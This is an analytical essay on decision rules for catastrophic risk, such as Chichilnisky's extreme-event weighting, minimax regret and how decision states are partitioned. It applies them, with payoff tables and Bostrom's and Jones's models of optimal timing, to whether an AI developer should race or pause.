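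No one faced a real pill or received any money, so the answers may not show what people would actually do. Expected utility can also explain much of the result. Parents' switches are unsurprising if having children makes people value their own survival more. The €152 trillion figure assumes that every extra euro is worth the same. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2016) drops that assumption and finds a plausible degree of risk aversion at which people with ordinary values for their lives would refuse the pill. The same degree of risk aversion makes a coin toss between $100 and $200 worth $149.98, so it doesn't imply absurd caution about small sums.

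Risk aversion can't explain why someone would refuse the bet no matter how many harmless pills were in the pile. Blasco and Chichilnisky say that some respondents were like this, and show how Chichilnisky's rule would account for them. Suppose a person values their life at $3 million and the prize is $220,000. As the chance of death shrinks towards zero, the bet's score approaches (1 − *w*) × $3 million + $220,000. If *w* is above about 7 per cent, that is less than the $3 million they already have, so they refuse however small the chance of death. But the e-mail specified only one probability, so we can't tell from a refusal whether the person would have accepted a smaller risk.

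An earlier experiment did ask people for a probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, asked 50 students to imagine that kidnappers would lock them up. They first measured how each student weighed the length and probability of detention. Then they asked what chance of being held for 40 years, rather than three months, would be as bad as being held for some intermediate time with certainty. They excluded eight students for inconsistent answers.

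Of the other 42, 17 gave roughly the answer their earlier choices predicted. Another 19 accepted less than a fifth of the predicted risk, and ten of those accepted none, which fits a rule with a heavy extreme term. The remaining six accepted more than five times the predicted risk, which is hard to explain with a rule that gives the catastrophe extra weight. Chanel and Chichilnisky regard the whole mixture of answers as consistent with the new axioms, but a theory that lets the weight vary freely from person to person is difficult to contradict.

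### Putting a price on an asteroid

An asteroid large enough to threaten human survival hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010), in *Asteroids*, put the damage at $120 trillion a year for as long as the planet lasts, and assume that no such impact will happen in the next 30 years. The present value of the expected loss is about $500 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $4 million at 10 per cent. They estimate that rapid global warming would cost about $65 trillion at 3 per cent. An expected-value calculation therefore gives asteroid defence a very low priority.

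Chichilnisky's rule adds a separate charge for extinction, a loss the two authors value at $600 trillion. They base this figure on $50,000 per life, which would imply 12 billion people, far more than were alive in 2010. With a weight of 1 in 100,000, the charge is $6 billion, about twelve times the largest expected loss.

They conclude that annual spending on asteroid defence should rise from $3.9 million to $170 million, a tenth of what they say the world spends on preventing global warming. This doesn't follow from their figures, because six billion dollars is about one eleven-thousandth of the cost of rapid warming, and the same fraction of spending on preventing warming is about $155,000.

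The $6 billion also doesn't depend on how often asteroids strike. It would be the same if a large one came once in 100 trillion years. The figure depends almost entirely on the weight, which the paper describes as "somewhat subjective". The paper also tries a weight of one half, which raises the figure to $300 trillion, but rejects spending that much because it would leave no money for anything else.

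### What expected utility already does

Expected utility does take rare disasters into account. Under it, anyone who valued their life at more than $10 million would turn down Arrow's cent at a one in a billion chance of death. The 5 per cent threshold in the earlier example also depended on giving extinction a utility of 0. If that utility were minus a million, the threshold would be about 5 in a million. Chichilnisky's theorem shows that for any given pair of options and any fixed limit on losses, some probability is too small to affect the choice, which is a much weaker criticism than that the theory neglects catastrophes.

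Someone who thinks asteroids deserve more money can therefore argue that extinction is worse than the calculation assumes, or that we should discount the distant future less. Either argument gives a reason for the higher figure, whereas putting extra weight on rare catastrophes raises the figure without giving a reason.

Peter Hammond, an economist at the University of Warwick, asks whether a theory could treat catastrophes specially and still use standard, countably additive probabilities. Hammond (2015) notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* that Savage's axioms guaranteed only finitely additive probabilities, and that Arrow and others added monotone continuity to get countable additivity. Without countable additivity, statisticians would lose the basis for calculating the probability of a range of outcomes from a density curve such as the bell curve.

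One part of Hammond's proposal assumes that money can improve a person's life only up to a limit. Suppose a person's life is now worth 90, unlimited money would raise it to 100, and death is worth 0. They might accept a 10 per cent chance of death for enough money, but no sum could compensate them for a larger chance.

He suggests giving extremely rare events infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The chooser compares expected payoffs in the usual way and considers the infinitesimal events only to break ties. Someone who gave death an infinitesimal probability would therefore take Arrow's cent, which is the opposite of what Chichilnisky wants.

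Hammond also considers events that nobody has thought of. The chooser can't assign probabilities to these events, but can assign them to how good each present option will look in hindsight. Hammond has a theorem for the infinitesimal part when there are finitely many states, but he only conjectures that the parts can be combined into a single theory.

### Racing and pausing

Under Blasco and Chichilnisky's version of the rule, a person who puts a weight of 1 per cent on the extreme term and values their life at $3 million would want about $30,000 before accepting any chance of death, however small. Taken literally, this means they would hardly ever cross a road. One could reply that staying at home also carries some chance of death, but if every option does, the extreme term is nearly the same for all of them and stops affecting the choice.

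Chichilnisky's theory also reduces to expected utility in the standard example, which has only three states, each with a fixed probability. No event is rarer than the least likely state, so sensitivity to rare events has no effect. For such cases, *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States* (Chichilnisky, 2011) suggests instead adding an option's worst payoff to its expected payoff. The resulting rule is not linear. Options paying (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a worst payoff of 0, but together they pay (1, 1), whose worst payoff is 1.

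Suppose the leader gives H and R a 1 per cent chance each and E the remaining 98 per cent. Racing then averages 98.7 and pausing 59.4. Both have a worst payoff of 0, so racing wins whenever the weight on the worst payoff is below 1. If H had a 60 per cent chance and E and R 20 per cent each, pausing would average 48 and racing 34, so pausing would win at all the same weights. The extra term doesn't affect the ranking in either case, and the ranking changes only because the probabilities do.

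Putting weight on the worst payoff separates the options if one catastrophe is less bad than the other. In the altered example, where pausing has a payoff of 20 in R, pausing ranks higher when that weight is above one third, assuming the three states are equally likely. If H and R each have a probability of 1 per cent, the weight must be above about two thirds.

The full rule, which uses infinitely many states, can distinguish between the options even when both catastrophes are equally bad. Suppose the first 20 states are versions of E, and after that versions of H and R alternate, with a combined probability of about one in a million. Racing's payoffs are then 0, 70, 0, 70 and so on, and pausing's are 60, 0, 60, 0 and so on. Neither sequence converges to a value that could serve as the extreme term. Mathematicians can prove that suitable measures exist, but the proof relies on the axiom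 of choice, which gives no method for constructing one. Chichilnisky accepts that in some cases no algorithm can make the decision.

The leader would therefore have to divide the extreme weight between the H worlds and the R worlds. If all of it goes to H, racing scores 100(1 − *w*) and pausing scores 60, so pausing wins when *w* is above 0.4. If all of it goes to R, or if H and R get equal shares, racing wins whatever the value of *w*. To choose the shares, the leader has to judge which of two nearly impossible catastrophes deserves more weight, and only a belief about which is more likely seems able to justify that judgment.

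## How dividing the possibilities changes the verdict

Whoever draws up a decision table chooses how to divide the possibilities into columns, and the same facts can be divided into three columns or thirty. Listing a state twice with identical payoffs doesn't change the results of maximin, the Hurwicz rule or minimax regret, which all satisfy Milnor's duplicate-state axiom. It can change the result of equal weighting, because the state then counts twice.

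The forum post *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson in which a film star will turn up in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. Staying put pays nothing if she is in Paris and $10,000 otherwise. Flying to Paris pays $5,000 if she is there and $6,000 otherwise. If the three cities are equally likely, staying averages about $6,700 and flying about $5,700. But the payoffs are the same for Los Angeles and New York, and if we merge those cities into one possibility and treat Paris and America as equally likely, staying averages $5,000 and flying $5,500. Minimax regret recommends flying in both cases, since the largest regret is $4,000 for flying and $5,000 for staying.

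### Splitting and merging states

Minimax regret loses this immunity when the new states have different payoffs. Suppose a pause in H could go well, and be worth 80, or go badly, and be worth 40. If the two are equally likely, its average is still 60. Racing still pays 0 in both. The regrets are now:

| | E | H, pause goes well | H, pause goes badly | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
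| Racing | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Pausing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Pausing wins, although nobody has learned anything about AI or rivals. Any even split would have the same result if the better half were worth more than 70. Maximin still ties the options at 0, and the Hurwicz rule still picks racing, because racing's best payoff is 100 and pausing's is 80.

A supporter of racing can reply by splitting R so that winning the race is worth 90 in one half and 50 in the other. The largest regret for pausing rises to 90, and minimax regret favors racing again. As long as each option's payoffs in the two halves average to its original payoff, a split can raise the option's largest regret but never lower it. This is because an option's average regret over the two halves is at least its regret in the undivided state, so its regret in one of the halves must be at least that large. Both sides can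 therefore keep splitting, since only the half with the larger regret matters for each option.

Merging states with different payoffs requires a number that the leader doesn't have. To combine H and R into a single state, "a dangerous world", we need the probability *w* of H given that either H or R holds. Racing then has an average payoff of 70(1 − *w*), and pausing has an average payoff of 60*w*. The regret of racing in the merged state is 130*w* − 70, or 0 if that is negative, and the regret of pausing in E is still 40. Pausing wins only if 130*w* − 70 is more than 40, which means *w* must exceed 11/13, or about 0.85. So anyone who labels a column "a dangerous world" and writes one payoff in each cell has used a probability, even if they don't state it.

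The other pairs have different thresholds:

| States merged | Pausing wins when |
|---|---|
| H and R | H has more than 85 per cent of the pair's probability |
| E and R | E has more than 33 per cent of the pair's probability |
| E and H | never |

If the two states in each merged pair are equally likely, merging E and R favours pausing, whose largest regret is 55 against 60 for racing, while merging H and R makes racing better in every remaining state. The adviser's beliefs can be the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which two columns the adviser merged. The original table also merges possibilities, since its 60 for pausing in H is an average over pauses that go well and pauses that go badly.

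### States that the choice can't affect

Some ways of drawing the columns are simply mistakes. Savage required the states to be independent of the options, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show what goes wrong otherwise. Michael Titelbaum, in a textbook chapter on decision theory, gives the example these payoffs for a country whose rival will copy its choice:

| | War | Peace |
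|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better in both columns, so dominance recommends it. But someone who believes in deterrence thinks the choice changes the chance of war. If that chance is 10 per cent when the country arms and 80 per cent when it disarms, arming averages −10 and disarming −30. Jeffrey, quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), says the dominance argument also needs the premise that war is equally likely whether the country arms or disarms. Someone could still argue for disarming on the grounds that weapons cause accidental wars, but they would have to defend that claim rather than rely on dominance.

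In an AI race the same mistake can favour racing. Suppose, for this example only, that if the rival races, racing pays the leader 10 and pausing pays 0, and that if the rival stops, racing pays 80 and pausing 60. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so it seems that the leader should race. But if the rival is watching the leader, "the rival races" is partly a result of the leader's choice. The remedy, as with the wording of H in the standard example, is to use the rival's policy as the state:

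| | Follows the leader | Races regardless | Stops regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Pausing | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Racing no longer dominates. Its largest regret is 50, which occurs when the rival would have followed the leader into a pause, and the largest regret for pausing is 20.

A rival with two possible responses to each of the leader's two choices has four possible policies. The fourth is to do the opposite of the leader, giving up when the leader races and racing when the leader pauses. This is a plausible way for a weaker competitor to behave. Against it, racing yields 80 and pausing yields 0, so the largest regret for pausing becomes 80 and minimax regret selects racing.

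Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three meanings of "independent". Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. This condition is too weak, since even studying and passing an exam would count as independent. Propositions are probabilistically independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. When people think alike, their choices can be causally independent without being probabilistically independent. Suppose two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other prisoner gets eight years. Neither can influence the other, and confessing is better whatever the other does. But a prisoner who is 80 per cent sure that the other will make the same choice has an expected sentence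 of 4 years after confessing and 2.4 years after staying silent.

If two AI companies have similar staff and similar fears, the leader's decision might be evidence about the rival's. Minimax regret has no way to use that evidence. It seems to need only causal independence between the two decisions, because regret compares what the leader got with what another choice would have brought in the same world. Whether ignoring the evidence is a defect depends on the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, which Schwarz says has gone on for more than fifty years without a consensus.

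### Principles for drawing the states

If the verdict depends on how the states are divided, a rule for dividing them would help. Gustafsson considers the finest relevant division, which treats two states as different if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. The option need not be available, because otherwise the list of states would change whenever the menu did. He worries that this rule would probably produce a vast number of states, since for almost any way of splitting a state in two, some conceivable act would have different outcomes in the two parts. Minimax regret faces a further problem. As the states get finer, each option's largest regret comes to depend on the single world where it falls furthest short of the best alternative, however peculiar that world is.

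Dividing by cause is more manageable. The standard example fits two yes-or-no questions, whether the leader's rushed AI would be safe and whether there is a reckless rival. Without such a rival, safe AI gives E and unsafe AI gives H. With one, safe AI gives R and unsafe AI gives the doomed world, where neither option has any regret. Minimax regret still picks racing, whose maximum regret is 60, against 70 for pausing. But whether a pause goes well also has causes, such as whether governments can agree on how to share the benefits. Adding that question splits H, and minimax regret then picks pausing. So this principle still leaves people to argue about which causes are important enough to include.

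A third approach is to give each serious scientific view its own state. Manski and his colleagues did this in their climate work, assuming that one of six prominent models was correct. Savage's group version of minimax regret treats the opinions of a group's members in much the same way. Both methods leave open whose views to include. Another problem is that an expert who values a successful pause at 60 has probably already averaged over good and bad pauses, using private odds that the table doesn't show.

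One might instead merge the states that the leader could never tell apart afterwards. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends the rule to people who learn only the outcome of their choice. In the standard example, a leader who pauses and ends up with 60 can't tell whether the state was E, where the regret is 40, or H, where it is 0. A leader who races could tell all three states apart, so this division depends on the option chosen and can't give the whole table one set of columns.

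### States nobody has listed

All of these principles divide up only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the list of states as the "known unknowns" and notes that decision theory does not address alternatives nobody has conceived. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account without more evidence or reflection. By that standard, the early industrialists were not aware of the greenhouse effect, so even a carefully prepared decision table would have omitted it.

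Hindsight makes the problem easy to miss. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) mentions a well-known study of American inflation that modelled the central bank as averaging over three economic theories from 1960 onwards. Economists hadn't yet developed two of them in 1960, so the study gave each of those two a starting probability of 1 per cent, as if the bank had already heard of them.

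Dominitz and Manski propose two changes to the usual table. The first gives each state a degree of membership from 0 to 1, instead of simply including or excluding it, and minimax regret multiplies each regret by that degree. If E and H have full membership in the standard example and R has 0.8, the largest regret for pausing falls from 70 to 56, below the 60 for racing, so pausing wins. Pausing wins whenever R's membership is below 6/7. Degrees of membership also reduce the effect of splitting H. If the version worth 80 has a membership of 0.8, its regret counts as 64, and racing stays ahead.

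The method doesn't work for maximin. When every payoff is positive, multiplying a state's payoffs by a membership of 0 makes that state, which should be irrelevant, the worst one for every option, so all the options tie.

Dominitz and Manski insist that membership is different from probability. Memberships needn't add up to 1, so the leader can raise one without lowering another. That is a mathematical difference, but it is hard to think of a reason for giving R 0.8 and H 1 other than a suspicion that R is less likely. Dominitz and Manski know the idea is untried, and they plan to find out whether real decision makers can state and use such degrees.

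Their second change is to add a state for all the possibilities nobody has listed. The leader can't fill in its payoffs, but may be able to put an upper bound on how much better one option could be than the other there. Suppose only pausing could be better, by up to 100 points. The regret of racing in the unlisted state is then 100 times that state's membership, and pausing wins once the membership exceeds 0.7. If racing could also be better by up to 100 points, pausing can do no better than tie.

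The first case is a version of the precautionary principle, which favours options we understand over those open to nasty surprises. For climate policy, Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid emissions cuts may be the safe option. With AI, each side can say that the other's plan is the less understood one. Racing would produce systems unlike any people have dealt with, and a long worldwide halt enforced on rival powers would also be new.

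### Admitting or excluding one extreme state

Removing H or R from the list of states settles the choice, as earlier sections showed, and so can adding a single far-fetched state. Suppose there is a plague that only advanced AI could stop in time, so that racing is worth 100 and pausing 0. The largest regret for pausing becomes 100, and minimax regret favors racing unless the list also includes a state where racing is fatal and pausing is worth 100. Adding that state gives both options a largest regret of 100. No further state on a scale from 0 to 100 can break the tie, so minimax regret can't choose between the options, just as maximin couldn't.

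Defenders of worst-case reasoning usually mean something milder than the worst conceivable outcome when they speak of "the worst case". The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* contrasts an ordinary worst case, such as losing a bet, with the possibilities a thorough list would have to include, such as physics having misled us all along. A contributor to the forum discussion *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* concedes that the choice of extreme scenarios could be called arbitrary, and relies on plausibility and judgement to exclude the wildest ones. In *What’s the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz argues that describing what we know about the future climate requires distinguishing several kinds of possibility, and that doing so casts doubt on whether the standard decision rules apply at all.

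People who have rough probabilities may prefer to ignore any state whose chance falls below some small threshold. Philosophers call this the de minimis principle, and Peterson's thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules Foundations and Applications*, treats it as one of a family of rules that alter the decision table before anyone chooses. Like the others, it depends on how we divide the states. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it keeps a catastrophe with a 5 per cent chance. If we split that catastrophe into a hundred equally likely versions, each has a chance of 1 in 2,000, and the rule drops them all.

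Degrees of membership handle extreme states better, because the leader can list them without letting them automatically decide the verdict. If the plague world and the world with the perfect pause each have a membership of 0.5, each adds a regret of only 50, and racing still wins with a largest regret of 60, against 70 for pausing. If the leader raises the membership of the perfect pause to 0.8, the largest regret for racing becomes 80 and pausing wins.

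## What a pause gives up, counted as regret

A pause could lead to deaths even without a far-fetched plague that only advanced AI could stop. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. A successful AI might prevent many of these deaths and much poverty, so anyone who proposes a pause has to say where these losses belong in the table.

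Deaths from delayed cures add to the regret of pausing only in E and R, the states where racing would have succeeded. In H, racing would have killed the same people and everyone else, so a leader who pauses has no regret, however many people die of cancer in the meantime. If those deaths lower the payoff of pausing in H by 10 points, they also lower the regret of racing by 10, because racing then destroys a slightly worse world. In R, the payoff of 70 for winning the race already includes the cures from the leader's AI, so adding the missing cures to pausing's regret of 70 would count them twice.

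Now suppose, as before, that a successful pause is worth 80 in H:

| | E | H | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pausing | 40 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Pausing remains the choice until its payoff in E falls below 20, so a pause would have to destroy more than four-fifths of the value of safe AI in E to change the choice. Larger benefits can also favor racing through R, because they make winning the race worth more. Once winning is worth more than 80, racing is the choice whatever happens in E.

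### Delayed benefits and lost ones

Whether the payoff in E could fall that far depends on how long the pause lasts and whose benefits count. If a cure arrives ten years late, humanity still gets it, but the people who died during those ten years never will. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes the cost of delaying humanity's expansion into space from the cost of never expanding.

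Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, counts only people alive now. He compares AI development to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without it. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever

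(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These figures also show what a pause costs existing people in E. Suppose one person in 40 dies each year until the pause ends, and the survivors then live for 1,400 years on average:

| Length of pause | Average years of life left | Payoff in E, if 1,400 years is 100 |
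|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 100 |
| 10 years | 1,100 | 79 |
| 21 years | 840 | 60 |
| 69 years | 280 | 20 |
| Permanent | 40 | 3 |

So the standard example's 60 is about right for a pause of two decades, and the payoff falls to 20 only with a pause of about seven decades. But counting only years of life also raises the payoff for racing in R, since people who survive a contested race may live just as long as those who never had to race. If that payoff rose to 100, racing would beat even a short pause.

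### Bostrom's best launch dates

In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage for each year people wait. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. One more year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

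In general, people maximise their life expectancy by launching when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *k* is the rate at which the risk decays. In the example this is about 19 per cent, so the best plan still takes nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. Some of the other best delays are:

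| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. The best delay is also sensitive to how people value their own futures. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, for example, the best plan is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best plan is again to launch at once. If extra years of good life are worth less the more of them people already have, the best delay is 4.4 years.

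The phased version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause afterwards, before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow as the easier problems run out. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent from then on. The best pause is about four months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent and three years if it is 80 per cent.

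If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan at a 20 per cent risk would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends heavily on the burst of progress after AGI arrives, which is a guess, and on developers being willing to pause then.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) studies a similar trade-off with income as the main benefit. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, while each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Another year of use therefore gains a tenth of a year's consumption and loses a hundredth of the value of a year of life. On these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States,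 a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000).

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
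|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these cases. Jones says the risk figures are made up.

In his second model, people take the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9 per cent. It rises only to 7.1 per cent if AI brings unlimited wealth immediately, because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. The average American's life scores 6 in this model, and unlimited wealth would raise it to 7. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however fast the economy grows.

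Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk much more than money does. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent with γ at 2. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

### What these limits imply for the table

We can convert these risk limits into payoffs for E. Suppose safe AI is worth 100 and extinction 0. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent to get AI, when the alternative is never having it, must value a world without AI at 71. We can calculate this value without knowing the actual risk, so we can use it in minimax regret.

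| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Value of never having AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, fast growth | 5% | 95 |
| Jones, γ = 2, fast growth, death rate halved | 29% | 71 |
| Jones, γ near 1, fast growth | 35% | 65 |
| Jones, γ = 2, unlimited wealth, death rate halved, little discounting | 91% | 9 |
| Jones, γ near 1, unlimited wealth | 93% | 7 |
| Bostrom, lives of 1,400 years | 97% | 3 |

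A permanent pause is worth less than 20 in E under the last three sets of assumptions, which involve either very long lives, a future that counts almost as much as the present, or wealth that never stops mattering.

But a permanent pause leaves the world without AI in H as well, so its payoff there can't stay at 80. On Bostrom's figures it is worth 3 in both states. Pausing then has a regret of 97 in E, and racing has a regret of only 3 in H. The same assumptions that make the lost benefits huge also make extinction look like a small loss, because if people would have had just 40 more years anyway, extinction takes only those years from them.

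If racing is still worth 70 in R, a permanent pause beats racing only if a world without AI is worth more than 70. When γ is 2, pausing wins by a wide margin if AI brings only growth, but by only one point if AI also halves the death rate. When γ is near 1, racing wins.

The pause would have to go wrong only when AI was safe all along for E to fall below 20 while H stays at 80. That could happen if governments refused to lift the pause until researchers had found and fixed a flaw, since in E there might be no flaw to find.

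### Future generations

Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology wastes an enormous number of possible happy lives, but that standard utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed. If humanity could flourish for a million years, a ten-year pause would lose one part in 100,000 of that future, and extinction would lose almost all of it. Pausing would then have almost no regret in E, while racing would have a regret of nearly 100 in H. This holds only if the pause ends, because a permanent one might also lose most of that future, depending on how much people could achieve without AI.

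Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse should use lower limits than his.

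In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom focuses on the well-being of people alive today but ignores what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

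Readers raised similar objections in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. On consent, he said that a patient who makes the final decision still needs someone to work out the trade-offs.

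That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison works only on the existing-people view, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing. Even a modest concern for those generations changes the dates a lot. Another reader recalculated the case with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. The best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 per cent. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

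### Whose benefits count among the living

Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours a shorter wait. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones. With γ at 2, his formula gives a person living on $8,000 a year a score of 2, against 6 for the average American and 7 for unlimited wealth. If unlimited wealth is set at 100, never having AI would be worth about 29 to that person and 86 to the average American. Below about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and value their lives, so the formula is a poor guide to what the very poorest would choose.

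These figures assume that everyone shares the benefits. One reader pointed out that if only a few thousand billionaires got the longer lives, average life expectancy would hardly change. That would lower both the payoff of safe AI and the regret of delaying it.

Bostrom rejects the view that life after about 70 adds little value. On that view, a delay harms old people less, while a failed launch could deprive young people of most of what matters. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He reports a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

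The benefits might also arrive without superintelligence. If other medical advances cut death rates sharply, existing people would lose much less from a long pause. Bostrom includes this possibility in some of his scenarios, but a reader reasonably objected that he never estimates how likely it is.

### How a pause could do harm

A badly designed pause could also make things worse, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously powerful state.

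One reader replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a real pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. The reader added that controls on nuclear material haven't led to global totalitarianism. That comparison is somewhat reassuring while frontier AI needs huge data centres, but less so if it could eventually run on ordinary computers, a possibility Bostrom also considers.

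A temporary pause could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that end quickly, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, from those that become indefinite bans. Bostrom suggests this could happen with AI if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since they may always prefer to wait a few more decades and their successors may feel the same.

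Bostrom's basic model doesn't have this flaw. Its best launch date comes when the risk falls to a fixed level, and that level is the same whichever year people do the calculation. A reader had thought the model might recommend the same delay every year because it counts only the people alive at the time.

Some of these harms belong in R, where pausing already leads to extinction, so they can't lower the payoff of a pause further. The others make a pause less valuable in E, H or both. Minimax regret is much more sensitive to the loss in H, because a loss of more than 10 points there would make it choose racing again, while in E the loss would have to exceed 40.

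## Regret tables for racing and pausing built from published work

A LessWrong essay from February 2026, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, uses minimax regret to argue for racing. Its author chooses this rule on the grounds that nobody can know the chances. The author assumes that a rival might secretly build superintelligence during a pause, and that the winner would gain lasting control. A country caught cheating faces sanctions or military strikes, but the author treats that loss as finite and much smaller than the gain from winning.

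The essay uses symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose subordination to a rival is worth 0, the status quo 10 and sole control of superintelligence 1,000, and that getting caught costs 50:

| | Rival cheats and would win | Only you cheat, and it works | Only you cheat, and get caught | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 1,000 | 1,000 | −40 | 50 |
| Pausing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

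Cheating wins by a wide margin, and would still win with any penalty below 1,000. The author concedes in a footnote that the argument is open to challenge if the penalty is something like nuclear war. The author also calls pausing "dominated", but pausing is better when the cheat gets caught, so it isn't dominated in the usual sense.

A commenter replied that the AIs might be the winners, in which case the country that cheated would lose along with everyone else and so would have no reason to cheat. The commenter also thought this risk would fall as researchers learned more, and that a pause would give them time to learn.

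To include this, we can add a state in which only you cheat, it works, and your AI destroys everyone. If extinction is worth −*X*, cheating scores −*X* there and pausing scores 10, so cheating has a regret of *X* + 10. Pausing's largest regret is still 1,000. Pausing therefore wins once *X* is above 990, at which point extinction is about as far below subordination as sole control is above it. The penalty for getting caught no longer affects the result.

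The author answered that the argument does account for extinction, which turns the prize into a lottery. But the model works only if the prize has a positive value. If extinction is valued at −10,000, the lottery has a positive value only when the chance of destruction is below about 9 per cent, and the author holds that nobody can establish such chances.

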